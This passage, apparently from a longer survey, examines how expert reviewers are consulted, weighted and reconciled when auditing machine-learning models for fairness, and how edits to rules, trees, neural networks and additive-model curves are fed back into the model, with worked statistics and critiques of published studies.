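where $\lambda$ sets how much to trust the experts against the data. Take a rule on which the experts and the data are 40 places apart. If the experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule pays twice as much as it would with a standard deviation of 1, because the formula treats agreement among experts as a reason to believe them. That is risky in a fairness review. Reviewers who share a prejudice will agree with one another, and the formula will then give their view the most force. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' input is no use to the model if they share a bias.

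Dropping rules made the intensive-care model less accurate on held-out patients from the same records. It made the model more accurate on the same patients after the database's maintainers had recoded some of the measurements, and on new patients treated between 2008 and 2012. Without the more disputed rules, the model needed about 400 training cases, instead of about 800, to reach its best performance on the newer database. However, performance fell when the researchers kept only the 53 least disputed rules, which they attributed to the model being too simple.

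A bank's past records contain the same errors and prejudices as the training data, so a bank that tested a corrected model only on those records could conclude that the experts had made it worse. To decide how many rules to drop, the bank would need records from another period or another lender. Gennatas and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which they could test only on patients from a single hospital.

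Digitale and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in their later study of children on ventilators. They measured it by the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is no better than guessing). Dropping the three most disputed rules raised the AUC from 0.791 to 0.799 at the second hospital and lowered it from 0.817 to 0.814 in the unit that supplied the training data. The researchers consider the gain too small to matter to patients, and it was no longer statistically significant when they dropped seven or more rules. Neither medical study measured whether the corrected model treated groups more equally.

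### The method applied to fairness

Wang and colleagues measured this in two studies with public datasets. The first used the Florida criminal records behind the COMPAS dispute. A RuleFit model with eight rules used race, sex, age, earlier convictions and type of charge to predict who would reoffend within two years. The researchers turned each rule into a short profile, such as a man under 31 who faces a felony charge and has two or more convictions. Then 100 people who had served on a criminal jury rated, from 1 to 5, the risk that a person fitting each profile would commit another crime. The second study examined discrimination against young applicants, using German credit records, four rules and 48 loan underwriters.

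Wang and colleagues wanted less biased people to count for more, so they weighted each participant by a personality trait. If participant $k$ gives rule $m$ the rating $R_m^k$ and has a trait score of $P_k$, the combined rating from $n$ participants is

$$R_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_m^k \, P_k$$

For the jurors, the trait was openness to experience, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas. For the underwriters, it was need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy hard thinking. The researchers ranked the rules by $R_m$, kept the two whose ranks were closest to their ranks in the data, and built a new model from only those two.

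| | Jurors, before | Jurors, after | Underwriters, before | Underwriters, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 56% | 81% | 0% | 80% |
| Selection-rate gap (points) | 37 | 16 | 60 | 12 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Both models ended up at or just above the four-fifths threshold, with some loss of accuracy. The advantaged group's rate equals the gap divided by one minus the ratio, so both groups' rates can be calculated. The share of white defendants with a favourable prediction rose from about 84% to 85%, while the share of Black defendants rose from about 47% to 69%. Among loan applicants, the older group's share stayed at about 60% and the younger group's rose from zero to about 48%. The disadvantaged groups therefore gained without the other groups being treated worse.

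### Did the experts cause the improvement?

The studies do not show this, because the researchers both consulted people and cut the model down to two rules. Removing rules tends to bring groups' outcomes closer together, whoever chooses which ones to remove, since a model with no rules treats everyone alike and has a ratio of 100%. It also lowers the AUC, and the AUC did fall. The credit model initially gave no young applicant a favourable prediction, so its ratio could only stay the same or rise.

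The questionnaire gives little reason to credit the jurors either. The researchers asked them how likely each person was to commit another crime, not whether a rule was fair. They then kept the rules on which the jurors' answers most closely matched the data. If the answers and the data reflected the same prejudice, they would match, and the researchers would keep the rule.

One of the two surviving rules uses race. The rules were "under 31 with two or more prior convictions" and "white with fewer than two prior convictions". No one can meet both, so the new model can produce only three scores. Presumably, defendants who meet the first rule get the highest risk score, those who meet the second get the lowest, and everyone else gets one in between. If only the lowest score had counted as a favourable prediction, no Black defendant would have received one and the ratio would have been zero.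 The ratio was 81%, so the model must have flagged only the defendants under 31 with two or more prior convictions.

On this reading, the race rule didn't change anyone's yes-or-no prediction, so it didn't affect the gap or the ratio. But it gave a white defendant with a short record a lower risk score than a Black defendant with the same record, and a judge who saw the scores could act on the difference.

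Even on these two rules, the jurors' ranking matched the data only loosely. They ranked the rules 4th and 5th, compared with 6th and 3rd in the data. If no other rule matched more closely, all eight were at least two places apart. That happens in only about 4% of random orderings, so a random ordering would usually have been closer to the data. Jurors decide whether someone committed a past crime, which may be poor preparation for predicting future ones.

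The researchers could settle most of this by fitting a model to each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight rules, using the same public data, and comparing the results with those for the jurors' pair. If most pairs reach a ratio of about 80% with an AUC of about 0.64, the jurors added nothing. If theirs is the fairest of all the pairs with that AUC or better, they probably contributed something, because a random choice would rarely do so well. The credit study can't provide this kind of evidence, because its four rules make only six pairs and a random choice would find the best one a sixth of the time. A second comparison, with every participant weighted equally, would show whether the personality scores made any difference.

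The widely used credit data contain severe coding errors, according to *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version in UCI's public archive of datasets. Nobody can recover an applicant's sex from the original records, because single men share a code with women who are not single. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list gender among their predictors. The same fault affects the figures for women in the German example that Ruggieri and colleagues used to illustrate lift. It does not directly affect a comparison by age.

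### Whom to ask, and how much weight to give them

Weighting by openness makes sense only if openness predicts prejudice, and Wang and colleagues did not measure their participants' prejudice. Lin and Alvarez (2020), in *Personality traits are directly associated with anti-black prejudice in the United States*, analysed two large surveys of white American adults and found weak correlations of −0.08 and −0.18 between openness and anti-Black prejudice. The surveys used a short, unreliable measure of openness, which makes the link look weaker than it is. A standard correction strengthens the correlations to about −0.14 and −0.30, which are still too weak to identify a prejudiced individual.

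The choice of questionnaire matters too. Ng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Associations Between Openness Facets, Prejudice, and Tolerance*, report that open people are consistently less prejudiced, but that the relationship is weak when researchers measure openness with the Big Five Inventory, which is the source of the sample questions that Wang and colleagues quote. The evidence on need for cognition looks even weaker. According to its title, one of the two papers that Wang and colleagues cite for it found that a high need for cognition can strengthen the effect of stereotypes on memory.

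The weights would also have had little effect even if the trait were a good guide. Dividing the combined rating by the average trait score $\bar P$ puts it back on the original scale without changing the ranking:

$$\frac{R_m}{\bar P} = \bar R_m + \frac{\text{cov}(R_m^k, P_k)}{\bar P}$$

Here $\bar R_m$ is the plain average rating, so the last term is the entire effect of the weighting. Suppose that openness averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.6, that ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between the two is 0.2. The weighting then moves a rule's rating by about 0.03 points on a five-point scale, which can reorder rules that are almost tied but few others.

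Organisers can instead weight experts by how well they answer questions whose answers the organisers already know. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* describes a standard version, the Classical Model, in which experts give a range for each answer and earn weight for ranges that are both reliable and informative. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports that, in a World Health Organization project on food-borne disease, this method achieved a better combined score than equal weighting in 62% of cases.

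Such tests can show that seniority is a poor guide to judgement. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians estimated older patients' risk of death within 30 days. Only two gave well-calibrated estimates. Both were surgical residents, doctors still in specialist training, and together they received 93% of the weight. This weighting may have improved the combined estimates, but it also made them depend almost entirely on two people.

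Performance weights reward experts for matching the records, which is a problem for a fairness review when the records show past decisions. If they show which applicants a loan officer refused, for example, the expert who shares the officer's prejudices may score best. Rewarding a match is reasonable when the records show something like whether a patient died.

A practitioner could instead measure the relevant bias directly. Each expert would rate several pairs of profiles that are identical except for race or sex, scattered among the other profiles. The experts whose ratings differed least within the pairs would get the most weight. This would take more of the experts' time, and anyone who spotted the pairs could give matching ratings. It would also miss bias that works through proxies, since an expert might treat men and women with the same profile alike and still rate profiles typical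 of women too harshly.

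## When experts disagree with each other or with themselves

Reviewers often disagree about the same rule, and a reviewer who rates it again a month later may give a different answer. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his coauthors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of unwanted variation "noise" in their book *Noise* (2021). Averaging several reviewers' answers can reduce noise, but it does not correct a mistake that all of them make.

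### Noise and shared bias

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's equation for the error in a set of judgements. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The mean squared error of a single judgement is bias² + noise². If $n$ people judge independently and someone averages their answers, only the second term shrinks:

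$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{noise}^2}{n}$$

Suppose that 30% of the people covered by a lending rule would default, and that lenders' estimates average 40% with a standard deviation of 12 points. One lender's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 15.6 points. Averaging nine lenders' estimates reduces it to 10.8, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 10.1. Adding more lenders cannot reduce it below 10, because lenders overestimate the risk by 10 points on average.

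Wahid and colleagues explain that a prejudice counts as bias if people share it and as noise if it varies between them. Averaging cancels much of the effect if some reviewers distrust renters and others favour them, but not if they all distrust renters. A panel of loan officers from one bank may therefore have little noise and a large bias.

Level noise arises because some people are harsher than others on every case. It is harmless in a review of rules if every reviewer rates every rule and the practitioner uses only the ranking of the average ratings, because a harsh reviewer shifts all the averages equally. Pattern noise, which arises because people react differently to particular cases, does affect the ranking. This includes occasion noise, the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences such as fatigue.

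### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers each read 100 rules and flag 20 of them as unfair:

| | Reviewer 2 flags | Reviewer 2 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 flags | 10 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1 passes | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 rules, but much of this could be luck. Two people who each flagged 20 rules at random would agree on 68 on average, because $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds this chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

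$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figure here is low because both reviewers flagged only 10 of the 30 rules that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants said whether an AI's answers would have influenced their decisions. They agreed on 91.7% of cases, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people, was −0.028. The researchers attributed the low kappa to the uniformity of the ratings.

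In a review of rules, high agreement with a low kappa can be a real warning. If two reviewers each flag four rules out of 100 as unfair, with none in common, they agree on 92% of the rules, but only on ones neither flagged, and kappa is −0.04. A practitioner should therefore report how many rules both reviewers flagged, along with kappa.

### How much experts vary

Kahneman's interest in noise began with an experiment at an insurance company. In his account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), the company wrote realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters read and priced a case. The researchers then took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their prices by the average of those prices.

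*How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports a median difference of 55% between premiums, roughly the difference between $8,000 and $14,000. Claims adjusters who assessed identical claims differed by a median of 43%. When Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they would expect, the median answer was 10%.

People also contradict themselves. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons about the same written cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least 20% of the answers reversed. An organisation with only one reviewer could easily miss this, because it has no other reviewer for comparison. It can check for this by including some rules in the questionnaire twice.

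Training may help readers agree with each other. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, five emergency specialists and five less experienced residents read the same heart tracings. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.399 among the specialists and 0.086 among the residents.

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, examined how such differences affect a model. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another dataset.

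The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the lowest was −0.01. The models agreed less about patients about to leave intensive care alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than about those about to die (0.267). Some of this disagreement may come from training on only 60 records, but the consultants' own grades differed to a similar degree. A hospital could get a very different model depending on which consultant it asked to label its data.

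### Disagreement about what is fair

These experts were mostly answering questions of fact, even if nobody could check the answer at the time. Dlugos and colleagues distinguish such predictive judgements from evaluative ones, such as how severe a sentence should be, which nobody can compare with a true value. A reviewer who objects to Rule 2 in the loan example (refuse renters with under two years at the address) may mean that short tenancies don't predict default, or that a bank shouldn't use them even if they do. The bank can test the first claim on its records, but not the second.

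People agree more readily about protected attributes than about other attributes. All 47 of Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students ruled out race and gender for a bail model. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about a wider range of facts that a model might use to predict reoffending, and found considerable disagreement. The researchers could predict with over 85% accuracy whether someone would call a fact fair to use from that person's ratings of it on eight properties, including its relevance, its reliability and whether people can control it.

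This suggests that much of the disagreement is about what the attributes are like, and evidence should settle some of it. If one reviewer thinks tenancy is relevant to default and another doesn't, the practitioner can check whether it is. Asking reviewers for reasons as well as ratings would show which disputes evidence could settle. The remaining disputes are about values, and it is doubtful whether they count as noise, because noise is unwanted variation.

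### Ways to reconcile reviewers

Suppose nine reviewers rate how unfair Rule 2 is, from 1 to 5. Two of them correctly identify it as a proxy for group B and give it a 5. The other seven consider it ordinary prudence and give it a 2.

If the practitioner averages the ratings, the rule scores 2.67. This is below the midpoint, so the practitioner probably keeps the rule, but the two objections still raise its ranking. Weighting the reviewers by personality or past performance helps only if the weights favour the two who objected.

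A majority vote discards their view completely. Voting works well when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, which may not hold for proxies. Suppose that each reviewer, independently, spots an unfair proxy 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a fair rule 10% of the time. The results then depend heavily on how many of the nine must object:

| Objections needed | Unfair proxies caught | Fair rules flagged |
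|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 61% |
| 2 | 80% | 23% |
| 5 (a majority) | 10% | 0.1% |

A majority vote catches a third as many proxies as one reviewer working alone. If an objection leads to an investigation rather than immediate deletion, requiring two objections seems much better than requiring five.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also found problems with voting. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was right in about 25% of cases, compared with about 44% for a model trained on the vote of only the most "learnable" consultants, those whose grades a model could best reproduce. The researchers recommend checking learnability before taking a vote.

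That result is weaker than it looks. Every test patient was about to leave intensive care alive or die there. Only grades A and E could count as correct, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. If most consultants avoided these extreme grades, the majority vote would too, and that alone would lower its score. In a later test that accepted less extreme grades, the selective vote did only slightly better than the full vote. Learnability is also a poor guide to fairness, because a model can reproduce a simple prejudice more easily than a careful judgement.

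Discussion lets the minority explain what the others have missed, but it can also silence them. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes how a group drifts towards the boss's estimate if the boss speaks first. He and Kahneman recommend that people record their own judgements before they meet.

Discussion may not bring experts' estimates closer together. Ewen, Canessa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, asked seven experts about the disease risks of releasing a rare kingfisher on a Pacific atoll. The experts made independent estimates, saw one another's anonymous answers, discussed them online and could then revise their own. Noise, the variation between the experts' estimates, rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four.

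Average differences for each disease ranged from 94% to 151% by the measure used for the underwriters. That overstates the contrast with the insurance company, because the measure turns small gaps between low probabilities into large percentages. For example, estimates of 1% and 3% differ by 100%. Ewen and colleagues think the experts disagreed about how the diseases would behave, and had not simply misunderstood the questions. Nobody knew the true risks, so the study can't show whether the revised estimates were better.

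With adjudication, a senior expert settles the disputes, and a minority view prevails only if that person accepts it. Sylolypavan and colleagues doubt that a reliable "super expert" always exists, but their evidence is thin. The consultants were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare senior with junior ones. They instead tested whether the consultants with the most learnable grades also produced the best models on the other dataset, and found a correlation of 0.51, which is little evidence about seniority. The hip-fracture study gives a better reason for caution, because the only two well-calibrated clinicians in it were residents.

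Keeping separate models preserves the minority view. In the loan example, the practitioner could make one model with Rule 2 and one without. The first grants loans to 70% of group A and 50% of group B, and the second to 80% of each. The bank would see how the dispute affects lending and could track both models' predictions over time. It must still choose one model to use, and if it instead combines their predictions by voting, the majority view overrides the minority view again.

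### Checking a person's consistency as they decide

Some software looks for inconsistency while a person is still working through the cases. Mazzoni, Guidotti and Malizia (2025), in *A Frank System for Co-Evolutionary Hybrid Decision-Making*, describe a system called Frank for people who decide cases one at a time. It trains a decision tree on the user's decisions, updates it after each one, and runs four checks:

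1. **Supervisor's rules.** If a case falls under a rule written by the user's supervisor, Frank imposes the rule's decision. This is the main safeguard against a user who acts in bad faith.
2. **Like cases.** If the user decided differently about an earlier person who was identical except perhaps for the protected attribute, the user must change one of the two decisions.
3. **Past behaviour.** If the tree predicts a different decision and a scepticism score is high enough, Frank proposes the tree's answer and offers an explanation. The user can refuse.
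4. **Group gap.** After a set number of cases, Frank calculates the selection-rate gap and lists past decisions that the user could change to reduce it. The user can refuse this too.

The scepticism score compares the tree's track record with the user's. If the tree proposes $\tilde y$ and the user $\hat y$, the score is

$$s = c(\tilde y)\,m(\tilde y) - c(\hat y)\,u(\hat y)$$

Here $c$ is the tree's confidence in its decision, $m$ is the share of the tree's past proposals of that decision that became final, and $u$ is the corresponding share for the user's decision. Suppose the tree proposes refusing a loan with 80% confidence, and 90% of its past refusals became final. The user wants to grant the loan, and 95% of the user's past grants became final. The score is $0.8 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 0.95 = 0.53$, far above the threshold of 0.05 that Mazzoni and colleagues used.

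The third check encourages people to be consistent with their past decisions, which can entrench a prejudice. A loan officer who has always refused renters with short tenancies will train the tree to do the same. Frank may then question the officer's decision the first time they accept such an applicant. The second check won't help, because it compares only people who match on everything but the protected attribute. The fourth would reveal the gap between groups, but the officer can ignore it.

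Mazzoni and colleagues tested Frank only on simulated users. One always gave the answer in the records, one did so 75% of the time, one tossed a coin and two were simple prediction models. On census data about income, they compared Frank with an older system that has only the third check. The user who always gave the recorded answer refused every suggestion from that check. For this user, the gap between men and women was 21 points with the older system and 3 with Frank. Agreement with the records was 100% with the older system and 83% with Frank, though the records were heavily skewed by sex. On data about promotions, the accuracy of the user who tossed a coin rose from 50% to 66%.

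The researchers programmed the simulated users to comply. When the fourth check listed past decisions to change, for example, the users always changed the top quarter. The smaller gaps result partly from that assumption, and a real loan officer might change none of the listed decisions.

The supervisor's rules are meant to guard against bad faith, but a poorly chosen rule can also override correct answers. On the Florida criminal records, the researchers wrote a rule that gave every defendant with a prior conviction the same answer. With only that check switched on, the always-correct user's accuracy fell from 100% to 65%.

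### Learning from decisions on which experts agree

Most organisations don't have several opinions on each case, but they do have years of decisions by individual experts. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose a way to find out from such records where experts would agree:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions.
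2. Select the cases in which it predicts a decision with at least 95% probability.
3. Estimate how each prediction would change if one expert's decisions counted for slightly more, and drop the cases that depend on only a few experts.
4. Train a final model on the experts' decisions in the remaining cases and on recorded outcomes in all the others.

The method is meant to correct for outcomes that capture only part of what matters. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether the child will end up in foster care. Many children at risk need help but don't need to leave home. De-Arteaga and colleagues applied their method to 46,544 calls from before the county introduced its model. The combined model identified calls that led to support services or a confirmed allegation better than a model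 trained on foster-care placements alone, and it predicted placements about equally well.

The obvious objection is that experts may agree because they share a prejudice. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept this, and tested it by simulating 20 experts who decide which emergency patients need priority. They measured the AUC against the patients' true need, which they knew because they had simulated it:

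| Simulated prejudice | Outcomes only | Outcomes and agreed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and rejects them all | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts reject all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method copes with the first three prejudices because they are either not widely shared or not predictable enough to pass the 95% threshold. It fails when a prejudice is both widely shared and predictable enough to pass. The threshold applies to any group of similar cases, however small, so if a bank's officers refuse nearly every young single mother, the method could learn to refuse them too, even if the officers treat women in general only slightly worse than men.

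De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest measuring how much the selection-rate gap changes when the experts' decisions are added, and treating a large change as a warning sign. The gap changed by 59 points in the simulation that failed and by 10 to 21 points in the others. A large change doesn't prove that the experts are prejudiced, since they may be correcting a bias in the outcomes.

In the hotline data, 40.5% of calls involved a Black child. The share was 48.8% in the quarter of calls ranked riskiest by the model trained on placements and 50.0% in the quarter ranked riskiest by the combined model, so both models ranked these calls as riskier than average. The two shares differ by 1.2 percentage points and their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, which suggests that the workers' agreed decisions added little to the racial disparity. But the placements come from the same child-welfare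 system as the workers' decisions, so this comparison could not detect a prejudice common to both.

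## Altering a rule and passing the change back to the model

Reviewers who judge a rule unfair can delete it, soften it, or leave the model alone and have a person decide the cases the rule covers. An edit takes effect at once if the model in use consists of readable rules. If the reviewers read a surrogate instead, the practitioner also has to retrain the original model to follow the edit, which can unintentionally change other decisions.

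### Editing a rule or a tree

In the loan example, deleting Rule 2 (renting with under two years at the address) closes the selection-rate gap but may cost the bank money. The rule refuses 50 people from group A and 150 from group B. Suppose 60% of the people each rule refuses would default, which fits the totals given earlier. Deleting Rule 2 then means the bank lends to 80 more people who repay and 120 more who default, and accuracy falls from 76% to 72%. Deletion suits a rule that has no legitimate use, but Rule 2 carries some information about who will default, because the default rate would be 60% among the people it refuses and 32% among all applicants.

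A reviewer who considers Rule 2 relevant but too harsh can change its threshold from two years to one. If half of the people it covers in each group have lived at their address for at least a year, the rule now refuses 25 from A and 75 from B. The grant rates become 75% and 65%, and the gap halves to 10 percentage points. The bank needs evidence of the length of residence at which the risk of default changes, or the new threshold will be as arbitrary as the old one.

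The effect of changing a rule's weight is less predictable. The loan model starts each applicant at 1, subtracts 2 for each rule that applies, and grants loans to those with a positive score. If the reviewer changes Rule 2's weight from −2 to −1.1, no decision changes, but at −0.9 the model grants all 200 applications. With many overlapping rules, the effect is more gradual but harder to predict, so a reviewer should check how many decisions a new weight changes in each group.

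When reviewers remove a question from a decision tree, they have to choose which of its two branches everyone will now follow. In the simulated cancer-screening process of Käppel and colleagues, one split refuses screening to women. A sensible reviewer would keep the branch that leads to screening, since keeping the other would refuse everyone. Either choice would reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women to zero, so the gap can't show whether the reviewer chose well.

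This edit keeps any later use of the same attribute, such as the choice between breast and prostate screening, but the discarded branch may have contained valid decisions. The reviewer can instead have the algorithm regrow that part of the tree from the data without the attribute. Regrowing suits a branch that mixes good and bad decisions, but it also removes justified uses of the attribute further down. If the data contain several protected attributes, the new branch may split on another of them, so Käppel and colleagues have the reviewers check it before continuing.

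### Teaching the edit to a neural network

A neural network has no rules to delete. Käppel and colleagues distil a tree from the network, let reviewers edit the tree, and then fine-tune the network, which means that they continue its training with new answers instead of starting over. They try two versions of the answers and keep whichever reduces unfairness with the smaller loss of accuracy:

- the edited tree's answer for every case;
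- the edited tree's answer only for the cases where the edit changed it.

The second version preserves what the network does better than the tree. A tree with 95% fidelity disagrees with the network on 50 of every 1,000 cases before anyone edits it. Training the network on all of the tree's answers would pass on those 50 differences along with the intended changes.

Fine-tuning the network worked better than using the edited tree itself to make the predictions, especially in complicated processes and where the planted bias was weak.

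They tested the method on simulated cancer screening records and on real records from a Dutch lender and a hospital's billing department. The model had to predict the next step in each case. The gaps are in percentage points, and the hospital gaps are averages for age and sex.

| Records | Measure | Original network | After correction | Protected attributes removed everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
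| Cancer screening | Accuracy | 89.0% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| | Gap | 99.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Loan applications | Accuracy | 82.9% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| | Gap | 51.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Hospital billing, age and sex used unfairly | Accuracy | 93.2% | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| | Gap | 87.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Hospital billing, no unfair use | Accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| | Gap | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Correction removed nearly all of the gap wherever there was one. In the screening data, it gave 3.2 points more accuracy than deleting the protected attributes, but in the loan data, where the attribute affected few of the steps, it gave only 0.5 points more. An organisation might reasonably decide that so small a gain does not justify a review. Käppel and colleagues accept that their method needs more labour, and probably more money, than automatic ones.

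The method also worked on harder simulated data. The researchers varied the number of protected attributes from one to ten, the strength of the bias from none to total, and the number of biased decisions from two to twenty. The corrected network always outperformed the one without protected attributes and kept the gap small.

The evidence is weaker than these results suggest because the researchers assumed a perfect review instead of consulting experts, and added the protected attributes to the real records themselves. In the loan data, they labelled 70% of the applicants who passed the first check as women and 70% of those who failed it as men, and declared this use of sex unfair. They assigned sex in much the same way at the final approval, but declared that use fair. The experiment therefore shows that the method can remove the uses someone marks as unfair and keep the others, whether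 or not the marking is right. Apart from these decisions, the researchers assigned sex almost at random, so other columns could hardly act as proxies for it, although they often could in real data.

Fine-tuning doesn't always take full effect either. In a version of the hospital data where only sex was used unfairly, the gap after correction averaged 3.6 points but varied widely between test runs. The researchers suggest longer or faster training in such cases.

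*FairLoop* puts these steps into a program that runs in a web browser. The user uploads the records, and the program trains a network and draws the distilled tree. The user then clicks on a split and either removes it or has the program regrow the branch. After fine-tuning, the program can draw a new tree to show what changed. The program handles only one type of network and only predictions of the next step.

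No one has yet run a user study of FairLoop. Its display could discourage good edits because it shows accuracy measured against the original records, which may be biased, so a correct edit can appear to make the model worse.

### Editing curves: asthma and old age

Additive models give reviewers something between a rule and a network to edit. Such a model assigns each attribute its own curve and adds up the values. For a patient with attributes $x_1$ to $x_k$ and a risk of death $p$,

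$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $a_0$ is a constant and $f_j$ is the curve for attribute $j$, such as age. A reviewer can redraw one curve without altering the others.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing these curves. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed jurors and underwriters.) The user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it only rise or only fall, or remove the attribute's effect.

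One of their models predicts deaths from pneumonia, using the records of 14,199 patients. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was probably real, because doctors may have treated people with asthma earlier and more intensively. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it could deny patients with asthma the care that had kept such patients alive. The team, which included a physician, removed the effect of asthma from the model. They considered this a cautious edit, since asthma may well raise the risk of death. These records can't show by how much, because the patients in them received the extra care.

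The age curve had a similar problem. Predicted risk rose with age, then dropped sharply after 100, to about the level of people 30 years younger. Few patients were that old, and those who reach 100 may be unusually robust. The physicians worried that the model would deny care to very old people who needed it, so the team levelled the curve at the value for slightly younger patients. They also replaced a sudden jump between 86 and 87 with a gradual rise from 81.

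Levelling the curve lowered accuracy by 0.0004, which is two of the 5,000 patients the team was using to check its edits. Both were among the 28 patients the edit affected, and the model now wrongly predicted that they would die. The small size of this drop is weak evidence of whether the edit was right, because the 5,000 patients came from the training data and so shared whatever had made very old people look safe. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average.

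A readable model made these patterns easier to find, with no loss of accuracy. *GAM CHANGER*, an earlier paper on the program by Wang, Kale and colleagues (2021), reports that two models too complex to read had the same drop in risk after 100. Their AUCs were 0.850 and 0.845, compared with 0.853 for the additive model.

Forcing a curve to run one way is useful when experts know the direction of an effect but not its size. A lender may be sure, for instance, that more missed payments should never improve a score. The program divides the attribute's range into bins and looks for the smallest change that puts their scores in order. If bin $b$ has $n_b$ people and a score of $f_b$, the standard method chooses new scores $\tilde f_b$ that minimise

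$$\sum_b n_b\,(\tilde f_b - f_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde f_1 \le \tilde f_2 \le \tilde f_3 \le \dots$$

Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the last two contain 30 and 60 people. The last two scores are out of order, so both bins get their weighted average, 0.37, and the first bin's score stays the same.

A physician on the team preferred this tool to a straight line when editing a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The risk should rise as a child's breathing gets faster than normal, but the model's curve wobbled. A straight line would have removed the wobbles, but also a flat stretch that the physician thought was meaningful, because children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe moderately fast without having sepsis.

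### Disagreement about one curve

The researchers also asked seven data scientists to try GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven had built additive models at work, and four worked in finance. One curve showed that the score rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level until 8%, and then fell.

Five of the seven thought the rise at the start made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. They still disagreed about what to do:

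- Two raised the score for people with little debt. One of them wanted a curve that never rises with debt, and argued that other attributes, such as the number of open accounts, already reflected experience. The other did not want the model to punish people for having no debt.
- Another was uncomfortable with raising the score and would have asked finance experts first.
- A fourth kept the rise but smoothed out small bumps in the curve.

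The participants broadly agreed about why the curve rose, so better data would probably not have settled the matter. A bank therefore needs to decide who has the final say before it hands out editing software. One participant considered retraining a model until it learned the expected pattern more objective than changing it by hand, but the person retraining it is also choosing the curve, and leaves less of a record of that choice.

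Many of the participants already edited models as part of their job. US lenders must explain refusals to applicants, and two of the seven said they had to remove odd patterns because explanations based on them would make no sense. They usually did so indirectly, for example by dropping an attribute.

### Correcting a model through individual cases

People can also alter a model without seeing a rule or a curve, by judging individual decisions and having the practitioner retrain the model on their answers. In Heidrich, Slany and colleagues (2023), in *FairCaipi*, each round goes as follows:

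1. The program picks the case about which the model is least certain.
2. It shows the user the prediction and how much each attribute contributed to it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects it.
4. If the prediction is right but sex counted in the biased direction, the program adds a copy of the case with the opposite sex and the same outcome.
5. The program retrains the model with the added cases.

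For example, if the model correctly rejects a woman partly because she is a woman, the program adds an otherwise identical man whom the model should also reject. With enough such pairs, sex no longer helps predict the outcome.

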